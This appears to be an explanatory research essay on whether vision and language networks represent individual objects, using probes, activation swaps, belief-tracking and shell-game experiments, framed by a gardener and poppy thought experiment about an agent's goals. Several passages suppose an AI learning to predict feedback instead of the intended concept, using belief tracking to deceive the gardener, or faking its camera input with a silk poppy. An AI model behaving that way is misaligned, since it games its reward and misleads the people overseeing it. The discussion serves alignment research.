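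Demski argues more generally that feedback based only on outputs can't distinguish a system that has learned the intended concept from one that has learned to predict the feedback. He suggests also giving feedback on how the system reaches its answers. To do that, people have to find out which variable the system is using, so it matters whether researchers can locate the representation of an individual object inside a trained network.

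### Objects inside vision networks

A vision transformer, a common type of image network, cuts a picture into small square patches and represents each as a long list of numbers. None of those patches is an object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether the numbers reveal which patches belong together. They left the networks unchanged and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on pairs of patches. Its best version calculated

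$$\sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two lists, $W_1$, $W_2$ and $b$ are numbers the probe learns, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability that both patches show the same object.

Always answering "different" would be right for 72.6% of the pairs. The probe was right for 90.2% on the best network, DINOv2-Large, making nearly two-thirds fewer errors than that baseline. How the network was trained mattered a good deal, since the probe reached only 76.3% on a network that had learned by filling in missing parts of pictures.

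Li and colleagues also made a picture with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2, the probe increasingly told the individual cars apart. In later layers it increasingly treated all the red cars as the same, so the middle layers are probably the best place to look for the gardener's poppy. Shuffling the binding information among the patches lowered a standard score for outlining individual objects from 35.1% to 28.2%, while supplying the correct information raised it to 37.0%. This suggests that the information helps separate objects, though the researchers don't claim to have shown that binding causes good performance.

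Singal (2026) found in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* that the signal weakens with distance. In the largest objects, the probe gave a 74% chance of a match to patches less than three patches apart, and 50% to those more than 22 apart. The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, about twice the difference that similar appearance alone produced. It grouped a part with its whole as readily as it grouped two patches of the whole. Two poppies in one pot would therefore be a hard case, and the signal wouldn't show whether the user meant the flower or a petal.

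### Switching which object a network reports on

Other experiments change the numbers inside a network and observe how its answers change. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) studied Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. They found that the model first locates the object in question, then uses that position to look up the object's colour and shape.

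To test this, they used pictures of four objects in a two-by-two grid, each with its own shape and colour, and had the model complete a sentence about the colour of one shape. For each patch, the model stores a "key", the numbers by which later steps find it. The researchers averaged the difference between the keys at positions $A$ and $B$ over many pictures, which left a difference $D_{A \to B}$ that depended on position and not on what was there. They then swapped the two positions:

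$$K_A' = K_A + D_{A \to B}, \qquad K_B' = K_B - D_{A \to B}.$$

In the layers that look up features, the swap made the model report the other object's colour 93–99% of the time.

This index is close to the pointers Pylyshyn and Storm proposed for human vision, because it picks out an object without describing it. But it points to a place in a still picture. If the objects moved, something would have to move the index with them, or it would fail like the region fixed in space.

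Language models use several kinds of index at once. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", asking what Tim loves. They then copied in the model's internal state from a question about Ann in a second list, where she came second and loved pie. If the model looks up the answer by position, it should now output "jam", which is second in the first list. If it looks up the name, it should output "ale", which Ann loves in the first list. If it has already stored a direct pointer to the answer, it should output "pie".

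The models used all three mechanisms. In lists of 20 groups, with three linked items in each group instead of two, position largely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. A formula combining the three mechanisms agreed 95% with the models' next-word predictions. Intervening on only one mechanism might therefore leave the others referring to the original individual. The mix of mechanisms also depends on training. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that models trained only on text relied mainly on position, while those also trained on images mostly matched the content, even when tested in text.

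Tracking an entity through a change is harder to study. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) examines how models update their bindings after a swap, but its entities are boxes named by letters, and each test has a single swap. An individual without a name, like the poppy, is much harder to follow.

### Does a network separate belief from fact?

An AI that cares for the poppy also has to distinguish the poppy's condition from what the gardener believes about it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how language models do this in very short stories. Two characters each fill a container with a drink, and may or may not see what the other does. The model has to say what one character believes is in a particular container, or answer "unknown" if that character couldn't know.

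The models appeared to label each character, container and drink by the order in which it came up, and to store the labels for a matching set together. To answer a question, they used the character's and container's labels to find the drink's label, then used that to retrieve the word. In Llama-3-70B, replacing the drink's label at the end of the question consistently changed the answer from the second drink in the story to the first. Each test used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly. When a story mentioned that one character could see the other, the model used another label to add what the observer had seen to the observer's beliefs.

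At least in simple stories, a network can represent a person's belief separately from the facts. An AI would need this ability to avoid confusing the poppy with the gardener's opinion of it. The same ability would let the AI predict how to deceive the gardener, and representing both the poppy and the gardener's opinion doesn't determine which one it pursues.

### Following one cup among three

None of these tests requires a network to follow an unnamed object as it moves. The shell game does, because someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and then shuffles the cups. For *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) made 12-second videos with three cups or three face-down cards and five swaps. No single frame shows the answer, and a guess is right a third of the time. Every existing model they tested scored close to that level. Gemini-3-Pro had scored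 80% on a set of real cup-game videos, but 31% on the subset with three cups, at least one swap and no giveaways such as transparent cups.

Liu and Lee also proved that following five or more identical objects through a video of any length is as hard as the well-known problem of combining a long sequence of swaps. If a widely held conjecture is correct, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this in general without writing down intermediate results. The proof doesn't cover three cups, but doing so helped there too. One model scored over 90% after the researchers trained it to write out the objects' paths before answering.

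Within months, other models had beaten these results. *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) still found openly available models near chance, but GPT-5.5 was right on 94% of the cup videos and 96% of the card videos, and GPT-6.1 was right on all of them. On videos of 107 real cup games, GPT-5.5 scored 68.2% and GPT-6.1 scored 92.5%. GPT-6.1 still scored 91.3% on mirrored copies of these videos, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers.

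Yang and colleagues also improved the weaker models without training them. A separate video tracker followed every cup. Just after the ball disappeared, the model had to identify the cup hiding it, and the program then read that cup's final position from the tracker. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from near chance to 100% on the artificial videos. When the model also saw the shuffled video while giving its final answer, it often used its own reading instead of the tracker's, and its score on the cup videos fell to 38%. Wentworth's puzzle divides the task in a similar way, since the user's drawing specifies the object at time zero and the code only has to follow it. However, the tracker method lowered GPT-6.1's score on the real cup games from 92.5% to 71.0%.

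A system that follows the right cup has some way of tracking one individual object, even if nobody has found it inside the network. But a poppy, unlike a cup, grows and replaces its matter, and the system would have to track it for much longer than twelve seconds.

### From an answer to a goal

The interventions on Qwen2-VL and the language models located particular objects or entities well enough to change an answer, but they didn't make any of those objects or entities the target of an agent's behaviour. A model that reports the colour of the wrong square has no goal involving either square.

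Researchers could test the further step with an agent that waters one of two similar poppies. They would find the numbers that seem to refer to the chosen poppy, replace them with its neighbour's, and see whether the agent starts to water the neighbour. Then they would switch the pots while the agent couldn't see them. If the agent kept watering the same spot, they would have found an index to a place. If it found the neighbour in its new position, they would have better evidence of a pointer to an individual.

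The researchers would also have to give the agent a chance to fake the picture with a silk copy of the poppy. As long as the camera is accurate, an agent that cares about the poppy and one that cares about the picture will both water the poppy, so watering alone doesn't show which one the agent cares about.
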